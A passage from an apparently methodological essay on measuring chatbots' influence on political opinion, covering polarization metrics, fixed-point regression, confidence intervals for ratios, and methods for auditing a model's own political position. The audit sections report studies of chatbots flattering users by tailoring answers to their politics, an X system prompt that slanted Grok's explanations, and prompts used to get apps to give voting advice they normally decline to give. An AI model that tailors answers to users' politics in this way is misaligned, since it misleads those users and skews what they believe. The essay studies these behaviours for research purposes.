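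This problem is easy to miss because researchers call both kinds of measure "polarization". *Dynamics of opinion polarization* (Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2022) lists published indices that include both the squared distance from the average and the squared distance from neutrality, so a reported 40% fall in polarization could refer to either. DiMaggio and colleagues make a similar objection to counting extreme answers, since a count can't distinguish two opposing camps from agreement at one end of the scale.

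The remedy is to report the variance and the average separately. The combined figure is useful to someone who only wants to know how far people are from the centre, but it doesn't show why they moved there.

### Gaps between groups and opposing camps

The group gap has an obvious political meaning and is easy to calculate from published averages. But it doesn't change when both parties move three points in the same direction, and it doesn't measure disagreement within each party. If half of the Democrats and half of the Republicans were at 1 and the rest of both parties were at 7, the gap would be zero even though the population was deeply divided.

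DiMaggio and colleagues argue that conflict between groups is most likely when their averages are far apart and the members of each group agree among themselves. Pulling everyone toward the same point weakens the first condition and strengthens the second. In the worked example, the gap between the parties falls from 4 to 3.2, and the standard deviation within each party falls from 2.2 to 1.8. *Understanding Polarization* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes nine senses of polarization and counts a smaller gap between groups as less polarization and greater unity within them as more.

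Any two of the nine senses of polarization can change independently. The standard deviation measures what Bramson and colleagues call "dispersion". They use "spread" for the distance between the two most extreme people, which is a poor measure of a chatbot's influence because it can stay constant if those two people never use one.

Another of their measures, coverage, is the share of possible positions that at least one person holds. It is relevant to Mihm's worry that chatbots leave out minority views, because a view held by a few people adds almost nothing to the standard deviation but still occupies a position. *Understanding Polarization* treats low coverage as polarization because opinions have contracted into narrow bands, whereas *Disambiguation of social polarization concepts and measures* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2016) treats high coverage as polarization because a variety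 of ideas makes agreement harder. Since a chatbot that made rare views disappear would increase polarization by the first definition and reduce it by the second, it is better to report the coverage itself without calling it polarization.

Bimodality means that opinion clusters in two camps with few people in between. DiMaggio and colleagues measured it with kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve, positive for a sharper peak and −2 for two equal camps with nobody between them. A pull of equal strength on everyone doesn't change kurtosis. It multiplies each person's distance from the average by the same factor b, so the numerator and denominator of the formula are both multiplied by b⁴. For example, a population split evenly between 1 and 7 has an average of 4, a standard deviation of 3 and a kurtosis of −2. If a pull toward a model at 7 moves the camp at 1 to 2.2, the kurtosis is still −2.

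Kurtosis is useful when the pull is uneven, as in the bounded-confidence models, where people ignore distant views. If a population starts out spread evenly from 0 to 10, and then everyone below 5 gathers at 2.5 and everyone above 5 gathers at 7.5, the standard deviation falls only from 2.9 to 2.5, which looks like mild convergence. But the kurtosis falls from −1.2 to −2, which shows that opinion has split into two camps. DiMaggio and colleagues found a faint version of this among American voters. The voters' opinions on a combined scale of social issues became less varied overall, but also moved slightly away from the centre of the narrower range.

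These measures each cover one issue at a time. DiMaggio and colleagues also examined how strongly people's opinions on different issues are correlated, which they call constraint. Constraint could increase if many people use the same model. Suppose that views on immigration and rent control start out unrelated, each with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 3. Half of the population then adopts a model's position of 7 on both issues, and the other half ignores the model. The correlation between the two opinions rises from 0 to 0.33, because someone who is at 7 on one issue has probably taken both positions from the model. Researchers would have to measure opinions on more than one issue to detect this.

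### Estimating the fixed point

None of the measures so far gives the point toward which people are moving. To find it, a researcher fits a straight line to the opinions before and after the conversation:

after = a + b·before + error

The slope b is the covariance of the two sets of opinions divided by the variance of the opinions beforehand. The intercept a is the average afterwards minus b times the average beforehand. Someone at the fixed point doesn't change on average, so ν = a + b·ν, which gives

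ν = a/(1 − b)

When the model's own view is at 7, the regression gives an intercept of a = 1.4 and a slope of b = 0.8, so the point of convergence is ν = a/(1 − b) = 1.4/0.2 = 7. With the same slope, the intercept would be 1.0 for a pull toward the midpoint and 0.8 for a pull toward the population's own average.

Rearranging the earlier formula for the change in the average gives the fixed point in terms of the mean shift:

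ν = average before + mean shift/(1 − b)

In this example, the point of convergence is 4 + 0.6/0.2 = 7. The mean shift isn't enough to identify this point, because a shift of 0.6 could come from a 20% pull toward 7 or a 10% pull toward 10. We need the slope to distinguish the two.

A plot makes the result easier to check. The horizontal axis shows people's starting opinion and the vertical axis shows their average change. Subtracting the starting opinion from both sides of the regression gives

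average change = a − (1 − b)·before

This is a falling line that crosses zero at the fixed point, and its steepness is the pull. The three cases in the example produce parallel lines with the following heights:

| Starting opinion | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull toward 5 | +0.8 | +0.4 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Pull toward 7 | +1.2 | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
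| Pull toward 4 | +0.6 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1.0 |

As in the earlier example, the rows differ in the direction of movement only for people nearer the centre. A study that recruits only people with strong views would have to use their movement to infer how people nearer the centre would move.

Researchers should plot the average change for each band of starting opinions as well as the fitted line, because the true relation may be curved. If people ignore positions far from their own, the change will be close to zero at the far end of the scale as well as at the point of convergence. The curve may also cross zero more than once. Where it crosses on its way up, people on either side are moving away from the crossing, so it is not a point of convergence.

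Plotting each party separately helps avoid another mistake. Suppose a conversation pulls Democrats 20% of the way toward their own average of 2 and Republicans 20% of the way toward their own average of 6. A regression on the whole population gives a slope of 0.89 and a fixed point of 4, although neither party is converging on 4 and the gap between their averages hasn't changed. A sycophantic chatbot that told users what their party believes could produce this pattern.

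In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) used a similar equation for pairs of language-model agents that argued about twelve statements. They modelled part of each change of opinion as a strength multiplied by the distance to an "attractor". The strength corresponds to the pull, and the attractor to the fixed point. Most of the attractors were near the opinion that the same model gave when nobody had assigned it a view.

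Some agents also tended to agree with whatever statement they were asked about. Brockers and colleagues detected this by asking about each statement and its negation, since an agent with a consistent view can't agree with both. Survey respondents can have the same habit. If a chatbot study only asks whether people agree that "the government should restrict immigration", a tendency to agree will push the estimated fixed point toward restriction. Asking half of the participants about the opposite statement lets researchers separate this tendency from the chatbot's influence.

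Many experiments instead measure how far each person moves in the direction the AI argues for. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues asked 304 people to rate claims from 0 to 100% before and after reading an AI's response. They recorded whether each person changed sides (a "belief switch") and how far the person's rating moved toward or away from the AI's side (a "belief shift"). Beliefs changed most when the AI's response was detailed and moderately confident in tone.

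These measures suit the experiment's purpose, which was to compare styles of response. But they treat the AI's stance as a direction, so they can't show whether people are converging on a fixed point on the scale. Suppose an AI argues for restrictions to two people at 2 and 9 on the immigration scale. If they move to 2.5 and 9.5, the average belief shift is 0.5 and they disagree as much as before. If they move to 4 and 8, the average belief shift is also 0.5, but their disagreement has fallen from 7 points to 4.

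### Pull without a loss of spread

The worked example has so far left out the error term in the regression. In reality, two people with the same starting opinion will take different things from a conversation. If these individual differences are independent of the starting opinion, the new variance is

variance after = b²·variance before + variance of the individual differences

If individual differences have a standard deviation of 2, the variance becomes 0.64 × 9 + 4 = 9.76, ignoring the ends of the scale. The standard deviation therefore rises from 3 to 3.12, even though the conversation pulls everyone inward. The slope is still 0.8 and the fixed point is the same, because random differences in the outcome don't change the line.

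Other measures disagree. The gap between the parties still falls from 4 to 3.2, but the standard deviation inside each party rises from 2.2 to 2.7. The mean squared distance from the midpoint starts at 10. It rises to 10.40 if the fixed point is the midpoint and falls to 9.92 if the fixed point is 7. A researcher who used only this last measure would conclude that the pull toward the centre had polarized people and that the pull toward the model's off-centre position had moderated them.

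Economists met the same problem when they studied whether poor regions catch up with rich ones. They call it beta-convergence when poorer regions grow faster than richer ones, and sigma-convergence when the spread of incomes across regions falls. For opinions, beta-convergence is a slope below 1 and sigma-convergence is a smaller standard deviation. *Sigma Convergence versus Beta Convergence* (Young, Higgins and Levy, 2008) derives the variance formula above and concludes that beta-convergence is necessary for sigma-convergence but doesn't guarantee it.

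In their data on 3,058 American counties, poorer counties grew faster than richer ones between 1970 and 1998, yet the standard deviation of log income per person rose by about 6%, from 0.273 to 0.289. The spread within states fell significantly in only two of the fifty and rose significantly in 24. Either local shocks pushed counties apart at least as fast as catching up brought them together, or the counties were converging on different levels of income. Both could happen with chatbots, and opinions could converge on different points if people use models with different positions.

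Any fall in the standard deviation of opinions implies a slope below 1. The slope equals the standard deviation after the conversation divided by the standard deviation before it, multiplied by the correlation between opinions before and after, and a correlation can't exceed 1.

If conversations continue with the same pull and the same amount of individual variation, and nothing anchors people, the variance settles at

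variance of the individual differences/(1 − b²)

This is 4/0.36 = 11.1 in the example, or a standard deviation of 3.3. A population that starts with a standard deviation of 4 would become less diverse, and one that starts at 2 would become more diverse. The same chatbot could therefore narrow the spread of opinion in a divided country and widen it in a country where most people agree.

A rise in the standard deviation from 3 to 3.12 can mean that the chatbot reduced diversity or increased it, depending on where the individual differences come from. If they come from daily life, people who don't use the chatbot experience them too, and the standard deviation without it would have been √(9 + 4) = 3.6, so the chatbot has reduced diversity by 13%. If the conversations themselves create the differences, non-users stay at 3 and the chatbot has slightly increased diversity. A control group can distinguish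 these cases, which look the same in a before-and-after comparison. It can also correct for regression to the mean, which arises when careless answers before the conversations make the slope look lower than it is.

Economists have debated which kind of convergence matters more. Young and colleagues cite Danny Quah and Milton Friedman, who both found sigma-convergence more interesting because it shows directly whether incomes are becoming more equal. For chatbots, the choice depends on whether the concern is a narrower range of opinion, which the spread measures, or a company's model drawing users toward its own position. Detecting that pull requires the slope and the fixed point, since it can happen even if the spread doesn't fall.

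### Uncertainty about the fixed point

Calculating the fixed point involves dividing by the pull, so the result is unreliable when the pull is close to zero. If the estimated shift is 0.06 and the pull is 2%, the fixed point is 4 + 0.06/0.02 = 7. If the true pull is 1%, the fixed point is 10. That difference of one percentage point in the slope is far smaller than most experiments can detect, yet it moves the fixed point from the centre-right to the end of the scale.

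Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, recommends a method that the statistician Edgar Fieller developed in the 1940s. Applied to the fixed point, it tests every candidate value of ν with the statistic

T = (a − (1 − b)·ν)/standard error of the numerator

The numerator is the predicted change among people who start at ν. If that change doesn't differ significantly from zero, ν stays in the interval. On the plot, the interval contains every starting opinion where the margin of error around the line includes zero.

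The table shows the result for the example population when the true fixed point is 7, individual differences have a standard deviation of 2, and the estimates happen to equal the true values.

| Pull | Number of people | 95% interval for the fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 4.9 to 13.7 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 6.2 to 8.0 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 4.5 to 22.5 |
| 2% | 1,000 | excludes no value |

A sample of 100 people is too small to distinguish even a strong pull toward 7 from a pull toward the midpoint. If the pull is only 2%, a sample of 1,000 provides no information about the point of convergence.

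*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) suggests that practitioners avoid Fieller's method mainly because intervals that run past the end of the scale look like a mistake. But statisticians have proved that any method which always gives a finite interval for a ratio can be wrong far more often than its stated 5%. This includes the ordinary bootstrap, in which a researcher repeatedly resamples the participants with replacement and recalculates the fixed point each time. By Franz's rule of thumb, the ordinary bootstrap is reliable if the denominator is more than three standard errors from zero. Otherwise, researchers can use Fieller's method or a special bootstrap that resamples T instead of the ratio.

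Franz also warns against reporting a ratio only when its interval is finite, because intervals selected this way can have a much lower chance of containing the true value. The same problem would arise in a study of many political issues that published fixed points only for the issues where they looked sensible.

The simulations by Brockers and colleagues had the same problem. For OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and for Grok, the estimated pull on some topics was close to zero, so the attractor could have been almost anywhere on the scale. They excluded Grok from a follow-up analysis of climate change for this reason. Newer models may well have small pulls on many issues, so researchers will need large studies to learn anything about their fixed points.

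A researcher can sometimes avoid the ratio. To test whether the fixed point is the midpoint, they can estimate the change among people who start at 5, which is a + 5b − 5. This change is 0 for a pull toward the midpoint and +0.4 for a pull toward the model at 7. The estimate remains stable when the pull is weak, but the effect is then smaller and harder to detect.

A riskier shortcut is to calculate the percentage of the distance to the model that each person covered and then average these percentages. If the model is at 7, someone who moves from 6.9 to 6.4 counts as −500%, although they moved only half a point away. A few such people can dominate the average. Franz found in simulations that averaging individual ratios can give biased results, and that the stated confidence level can become less accurate as the sample grows. The regression avoids this because it estimates one slope from everyone's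 data.

### Testing the loss of spread

A test for a difference in averages doesn't measure the spread, so the ratio of standard deviations needs a separate test. The Brown–Forsythe test can compare the spread of opinions in a group that talked to a chatbot with the spread in a group that didn't. It replaces each person's opinion with its distance from their group's median, then tests whether the average distance differs between the groups. Using the median makes the test less sensitive to skewed opinions than the standard F-test of two variances, which assumes a bell curve.

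The Brown–Forsythe test assumes that the groups contain different people. To compare the same people before and after a conversation, a researcher can resample people, keeping each person's two answers together, and recalculate the ratio of standard deviations each time. This ordinary bootstrap causes little trouble because the ratio's denominator, the original standard deviation, is far from zero.

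Random assignment may leave the groups with slightly different spreads at the start. *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?*, a review of medical trials, adjusted for this by including the ratio of the groups' variances at the start in its model of the ratio at the end. The same adjustment would work for opinions.

Medical trials also show how hard it is to detect a change in spread. Mills, Higgins and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects*, reanalysed a trial of online therapy for depression with 210 people at follow-up. The standard deviation of the depression scores was 11.2 with therapy and 13.5 without it, a ratio of 0.83, which is close to the 0.8 in the worked example. The Brown–Forsythe test gave a p-value of 0.062, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Adjusting for people's initial scores reduced the difference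 in variance by more than half. This fits the trial's original finding that the therapy helped the most depressed patients most, much as a chatbot moves people more the further they are from its fixed point.

If opinions follow a bell curve, a study needs roughly 160 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ratio of 0.8 between the groups' standard deviations. It needs about 700 per group for a ratio of 0.9 and about 3,000 for 0.95. An experiment with a few hundred participants that finds no significant change in spread therefore does not show that the chatbot left the spread unchanged.

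## Finding out where the model itself stands

If people who talk to a chatbot about immigration converge on a rating of 7, the chatbot's own answers may also lie at 7. But people could also converge there because one party is easier to persuade than the other, or because the facts in a balanced answer favour one side. Researchers therefore have to measure the model's position separately.

Researchers can question the model directly, give it writing tasks, have it edit people's texts, or collect the answers it gives real users. These methods often produce different results for the same model.

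### Direct questions

In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in 479 American election races. It put the question to each model three times per race, with instructions to name one candidate without hedging. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97.4% of the answers that named a major-party candidate, while Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 91.7%.

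These figures show which side each model is on, but not how far. A model just left of centre and one on the far left could both pick the Democrat in almost every race. The percentages also leave out refusals, which made up 313 of GPT's 1,437 answers and 375 of Grok's. When Convovo turned off web search and supplied the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43.

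OpenAI objected that Convovo had tested the interface for software developers, and that the ChatGPT app declines to tell people whom to vote for. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Convovo's head, Tapan Parikh, later used simple prompts to get the apps to answer, and their choices largely matched his earlier results. The apps therefore seem to have the preference too, but someone who asks an ordinary question won't see it stated.

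Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions* describes a Washington Post test in which Grok gave more right-leaning responses than its rivals but still presented left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones.

The wording of a question can also change the answer. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten political topics in the US, the UK and Australia, using pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for closed models. On average, the answers differed by 0.74 points on a five-point scale, or 1.9 points on a scale from 0 to 10. An audit with a single wording could therefore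 place the same model at 4 or at 6, depending on the wording it used.

A questionnaire's design can also distort a model's answers. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* criticizes a study that used such a restrictive prompt that the model never declined to give an opinion. The study also put dozens of questions into one prompt, so earlier answers could have influenced later ones.

A model's answers to policy questions don't necessarily predict its voting advice. In February and March 2026, Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues gave several models, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, the questions that a Danish news outlet uses to match voters with candidates. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*, every model's answers placed it at or left of the centre, near parties such as the Social Democrats and The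 Alternative.

Brandl's team then built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers and asked chatbots which party each voter should choose. The chatbots recommended three parties disproportionately often: the Red–Green Alliance on the left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the right. Some models never made the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats their first choice. The favoured parties come from across the spectrum, so the models' own answers don't explain this bias. It may partly reflect how often each party appears in the training data. A researcher who studies the effect of voting advice should therefore measure the advice itself, not infer it from the model's own answers.

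### Writing tasks

People often ask chatbots to write or explain something without asking for an opinion. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) examined this use before Sweden's parliamentary election in September 2026. The researchers took 97 policy proposals from Swedish voter guides and added ten of their own. They combined these with 77 writing tasks, such as policy briefs, speeches and Instagram captions, and neutral, favourable and unfavourable framings. Six models produced 148,302 responses.

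Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each text on a five-step scale from "only pro" to "only con", which the researchers scored from +2 to −2. A model's position on a proposal is its average score across the neutral prompts. For example, when the proposal was to introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts that were only in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 only against. Its position was

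(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20)/74 = −0.46

Three refusals don't count toward the average. The average also conceals that Grok wrote one-sided texts in both directions, depending on the task.

The models differed in style as well as position. GPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues. On 50 issues, at least half of Grok's texts argued only for the proposal. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles. Grok differed most on migration, crime and gender. It scored +1.22 on whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged −0.03.

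When given neutral prompts, every model argued against each proposal in fewer than half of its texts. This is probably partly because the prompts weren't entirely neutral. One asked for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which presupposes that it should. The models were able to write opposing texts, and did so at least 97% of the time when the prompt called the proposal a bad idea.

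The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender, a liberal proposal, but also +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, a conservative one. If we reverse the sign of the second score and average the two, these models score +0.02, which is almost neutral, and Grok scores −1.19. The two proposals aren't exact opposites, but the comparison suggests that Grok's conservative lean is real and that the other models mostly agreed with whichever proposal they were given.

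Bruinsma and colleagues also compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, at an average distance of 1.45 to 1.52 points per issue, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. The conservative Moderates were practically as close to Grok. These distances are hard to interpret because the voter guides score every party as −2, −1, +1 or +2, with no neutral option. A model that always wrote balanced texts would be one or two points away from every party on every issue.

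The results also depend on how accurate the automated classifier is, and the researchers hadn't finished checking it against human coders. A more basic problem is that the scores measure how one-sided a text is, not how far the policy goes, which makes them hard to compare with a fixed point. A text that wholeheartedly supports a small tax cut scores +2, but a person who wants only a small tax cut would be near the middle of most opinion scales.

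### Edits and explanations of people's posts

A model can also change opinions by editing what people write to one another. Before using such edits in their network simulations, Tsirtsis and colleagues measured them in nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. They gave the models human-written arguments and Twitter posts on 13 contested topics and asked for a social media post or an improved version, with instructions to preserve the original voice and meaning.

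Classifiers then scored the original and the edited text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the difference between the two scores is the editing bias. Gemma 3, for instance, shifted Twitter posts toward "in favour" on feminism, abortion and every other topic in that dataset except atheism. Other models gave broadly similar results, though the bias wasn't significant for every combination of model and topic. The main analysis left out edits that reversed a post's stance, since users would be unlikely to publish them, but including them made little difference.

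Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked the models to make a statement on each topic. The models' stated opinions correlated with their editing bias at r = .41, so stated opinions explain only about a sixth of the variation in editing bias (r² = 0.17). On atheism, the models expressed positive opinions but tended to make people's posts less favourable to it. A questionnaire about atheism would therefore have predicted the wrong direction of influence on people who read posts edited by these models.

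Editing is useful for measuring the model's position because the auditor knows the opinion a text expresses before and after. The regression from the previous section then gives the opinion that editing leaves unchanged. This fixed point describes how the model treats texts, and estimating it requires no data on whether readers change their minds. It may not apply to conversations, where the model isn't trying to preserve anybody's meaning.

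A company can also change its product's position without changing the model. X has a button called "Explain this post" that gets context from Grok on other people's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced the feature from X's published prompt and ran it on 39 posts that supported abortion rights and 39 that opposed them. They generated five explanations per post, each with three claims, and used GPT-5.4 to classify the resulting 1,170 claims.

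For posts supporting abortion rights, 35% of the claims agreed with the post and 10% opposed it. For posts opposing abortion, most claims agreed with the post and 4% opposed it. After allowing for repeated measurements, the claims were 24 percentage points more likely to agree with a post opposing abortion than with one supporting abortion rights (95% interval 9 to 38 points).

The prompt contained four guidelines, which the researchers removed one at a time. The guideline telling Grok to offer "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" accounted for an estimated 20 points of the 24-point difference, and without it the remaining bias was no longer significant. An auditor who tested Grok without X's prompt would have missed most of the effect. "Grok's position" is therefore too vague a description, because the position depends on the product and its instructions.

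### What real users receive

A chatbot's answer can also depend on what it has stored about the user. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports an audit of 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. In the last four days before the 2026 midterms, a browser extension sent political questions through each participant's own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without being told whether memory was on.

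Asking twice with the same setting matters because ChatGPT rarely repeats an answer exactly. Ratings differed by 0.12 standard deviations more between a personalized and a non-personalized answer than between two non-personalized answers. Memory moved answers an average of 0.10 standard deviations toward the participant's own party. The slant came from what the answers emphasized. ChatGPT openly recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote.

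The results are preliminary. The summary in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026), published on 10 November, mentioned a difference in how the answers cited government websites, but CITP's version of 18 November finds no substantial difference in sources. The effect of memory is also small, about 0.14 points toward each user's side when the judges' scale is converted to a 0 to 10 scale.

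Chatbots can adapt far more when users reveal their politics in the conversation. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. Each simulated user had a randomly assigned political identity, revealed it in small talk, asked a political question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT adapted to every kind of user, while Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Claude took a position with almost nobody except strongly conservative users. It took one with 35% of them but didn't adopt their views. Grok agreed with conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers.

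The systems adapted to users much less when a question had a settled answer. Five of the six gave firm answers on climate change and Nazism whatever the user's politics. All six agreed with users about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so when a system doesn't adapt on politics, the reason is probably its developers' choices and not a lack of ability. Those choices can change between releases. On abortion, Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives, but Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives.

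Timoneda's effects may be larger than CITP's because the simulated users brought up their politics and insisted on an answer, while CITP's participants had real accounts with memories about many topics, such as recipes and work. Random assignment makes Timoneda's results easier to interpret because the users differed only in their identities, but CITP's results give a better idea of what people normally see.

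### Whether a model has one position

Conversations between models suggest that models have opinions of their own, although the results above could mean that they merely respond to their prompts. Brockers and colleagues estimated the attractors, or points of opinion, toward which pairs of arguing models moved. They found that the two models' opinions usually approached a common point after one round of discussion. On scientific questions such as vaccination, these attractors lay near the consensus view, and on questions of taste they lay closer to neutral.

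Retraining a model also moved its attractor. The researchers trained five copies of the open model Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, one for each level of agreement that the issue is important. Each copy's attractor shifted toward the opinion in its training messages. The copy trained on strong disagreement was the only model in the comparison with an attractor on the "disagree" side. This is good evidence that an attractor reflects something stored in the model and isn't just a product of the conversation.

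An average opinion can still be misleading. Two models may both average 0 on a scale from −2 to +2 even if one always answers "neutral" and the other is equally likely to give any answer. Brockers and colleagues tell them apart by the entropy of their answers, which is low when a model nearly always gives the same answer and high when its answers are spread out. Mixtral, GPT-4o-mini and Grok gave neutral answers, while the neutral averages of Llama and Qwen mostly came from scattered answers. Models with higher entropy also changed their opinions less predictably in the next round.

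People may change a model's views more than it changes theirs. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) gave each of 266 Americans one of 50 controversial topics. Some debated their topic for at least ten minutes with a GPT-4o chatbot instructed to argue against their initial view, while the control group read a fixed statement.

| Group | Average change in people's opinions | Average change in the chatbot's opinion |
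|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | 0.75 | – |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Chatbot with personal information about the user | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The changes are in points on a five-point scale, regardless of direction. People who talked to a chatbot did not change significantly more than the control group. The average distance between people and the standard chatbot still fell from 3.5 points to 1.7, mostly because the chatbot moved. Participants noticed the convergence but underestimated it.

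Jiang and colleagues attribute the chatbot's movement to its tendency to give in to users. But they assigned the chatbot its opinion and didn't measure the position it would have taken without instructions. If GPT-4o's own position on most topics is moderate, the chatbot may have drifted back toward it as the instructions lost their influence. The chatbot typically moved toward neutral without changing sides, which fits both explanations. Giving the chatbot an extreme version of the participant's own view would help separate the two explanations, because a chatbot that returns to a moderate position would then move away from the user.

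In either case, the opinion a chatbot expresses at the start of a conversation doesn't reliably predict what it will say later, so researchers need to score the whole transcript, or at least the first and last answers.

### What sycophancy and memory do to the fixed point

Suppose users move 20% of the way toward the answer they receive. They stop moving only if the answer matches their own opinion, so the fixed point depends on how the chatbot's answers vary with the user's opinion. The table shows four ways a chatbot could answer the two Democrats at 1 and 3 and the two Republicans at 7 and 9.

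| Chatbot's behaviour | Answers to users at 1, 3, 7 and 9 | Where users stop moving | Fixed point from one regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the same answer | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Answers halfway between 5 and the user's opinion | 3, 4, 6, 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Agrees with Republicans, answers 5 to Democrats | 5, 5, 7, 9 | 5 for Democrats; Republicans never move | 8 |
| Gives each party its own answer | 3, 3, 7, 7 | 3 for Democrats, 7 for Republicans | 5 |

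The third chatbot, which behaves as Grok did on abortion, moves only the Democrats, and toward the centre. They go to 1.8 and 3.4, while the Republicans stay at 7 and 9. As a result, the regression has a slope of 0.9 and a fixed point of 8, which could mislead a researcher into concluding that the chatbot is drawing people toward a right-wing position, even though nobody received an answer of 8.

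A single regression is also misleading when a chatbot gives each party its own answer, as the previous section showed. Plotting the chatbot's answers against the users' opinions reveals both problems. There is a single fixed point only if the plotted answers cross the diagonal, where the answer equals the user's opinion, exactly once.

Memory can produce any of these patterns without the user mentioning politics, though on CITP's figures its effect is currently small. If Democrats and Republicans are four points apart on an issue and memory moves the answers each side gets 0.14 points toward that side's view, the answers follow about 7% of the difference between users, compared with 50% in the table's second row. But a developer could change this with an update, and a model could also learn from user feedback to follow users' views more closely. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart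 Through User Feedback* (2026) found that, after training on such feedback, telling the small model Mistral-7B whether the user was a Democrat or a Republican changed 19–24% of its answers, but only 3–4% for the even smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### How to report a position

Researchers can measure a model's position well enough to compare it with a fixed point, although no single number describes the model in every situation. The following procedure combines the methods above.

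1. Choose the product and the scale first. Test the app, model version, instructions and memory setting that the study's participants will use. Have judges place each answer on the same 0-to-10 scale that participants use for their own opinions, because the percentage of answers favouring a party can't be compared with a fixed point of 7.

2. Decide on the main measure before looking at users' opinions. If five methods place a model at 4, 5, 5.5, 6 and 7, one of them will agree with almost any fixed point in that range.

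3. Ask about the issue in many ways. Use both sides' vocabulary, ask about each proposal and its opposite, and include the kinds of request that participants will make. Repeat each prompt in a fresh conversation, and report refusals and the distribution of the answers as well as the average.

4. Vary what the model knows about the user. Include users with opinions across the whole scale, and plot the answers against those opinions. Some users should have an irrelevant memory as a control. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) uses the fact that someone keeps a houseplant on their desk. If party membership changes the answers no more than the houseplant does, the model isn't responding to politics.

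5. Check the AI judge against people. Human coders should score a random sample of the answers, and the average difference between their scores and the judge's can then correct the full set. This is the basic idea of prediction-powered inference, which *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) applies to audits of how models answer questions about political candidates.

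6. Calculate the uncertainty from the variation between prompts. Suppose that 40 prompts, with 25 answers each, give an average of 6.8, and that the averages for individual prompts have a standard deviation of 1.5. The 95% interval is about 6.3 to 7.3. Treating all 1,000 answers as independent would give a misleadingly narrow interval of about 6.7 to 6.9, because 25 answers to the same prompt share the effect of its wording.

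7. Date the result and repeat the measurement when the study ends. During the 2024 American election, researchers at MIT collected 16 million answers from chatbots. As Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reports, the traits that models associated with the candidates shifted over time.

If human coders score the answers in this example 0.3 points lower than the AI judge on average, the corrected position is 6.5, with an interval of about 6.0 to 7.0. A full report might read: "In the first week of November, with memory off, the app's position on immigration restrictions was 6.5 (6.0 to 7.0). It refused 4% of requests, and its answers moved 0.1 points toward the user for each point of disagreement." A fixed point between 6.2 and 8.0 would be consistent with a pull toward that position, but one between 4.5 and 5.5 would need another explanation.

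## Designing a study that can separate the two explanations

To distinguish moderation from a pull toward the model's views, researchers can randomly assign people to versions of the same chatbot with different views. If the position people move toward depends on which version they used, the model is pulling them. The reliability of this comparison depends on the choice of issues, control groups and sample size.

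### Choosing the issues

A study can separate the explanations only if each predicts that opinions will converge on a different number on the scale. The midpoint of the immigration scale is 5. Suppose that the public's average is 4, migration specialists average 3 and the chatbot's own answers are at 7. Convergence near 5 then suggests moderation, and convergence near 7 suggests a pull toward the model. People who converge on 4 may be learning what everybody else thinks, and people who converge on 3 may be learning facts that specialists already know.

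A model's overall lean doesn't reliably predict its position on any one issue. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 models with American voters issue by issue. On healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare, a large majority of the models were to the left of the average strong Democrat. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most fell between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. Mistral Large was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing.

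Issues like healthcare are especially useful when the model is to the left of most Democrats. If it pulls people toward its own views, many Democrats will move further left, which moderation can't explain.

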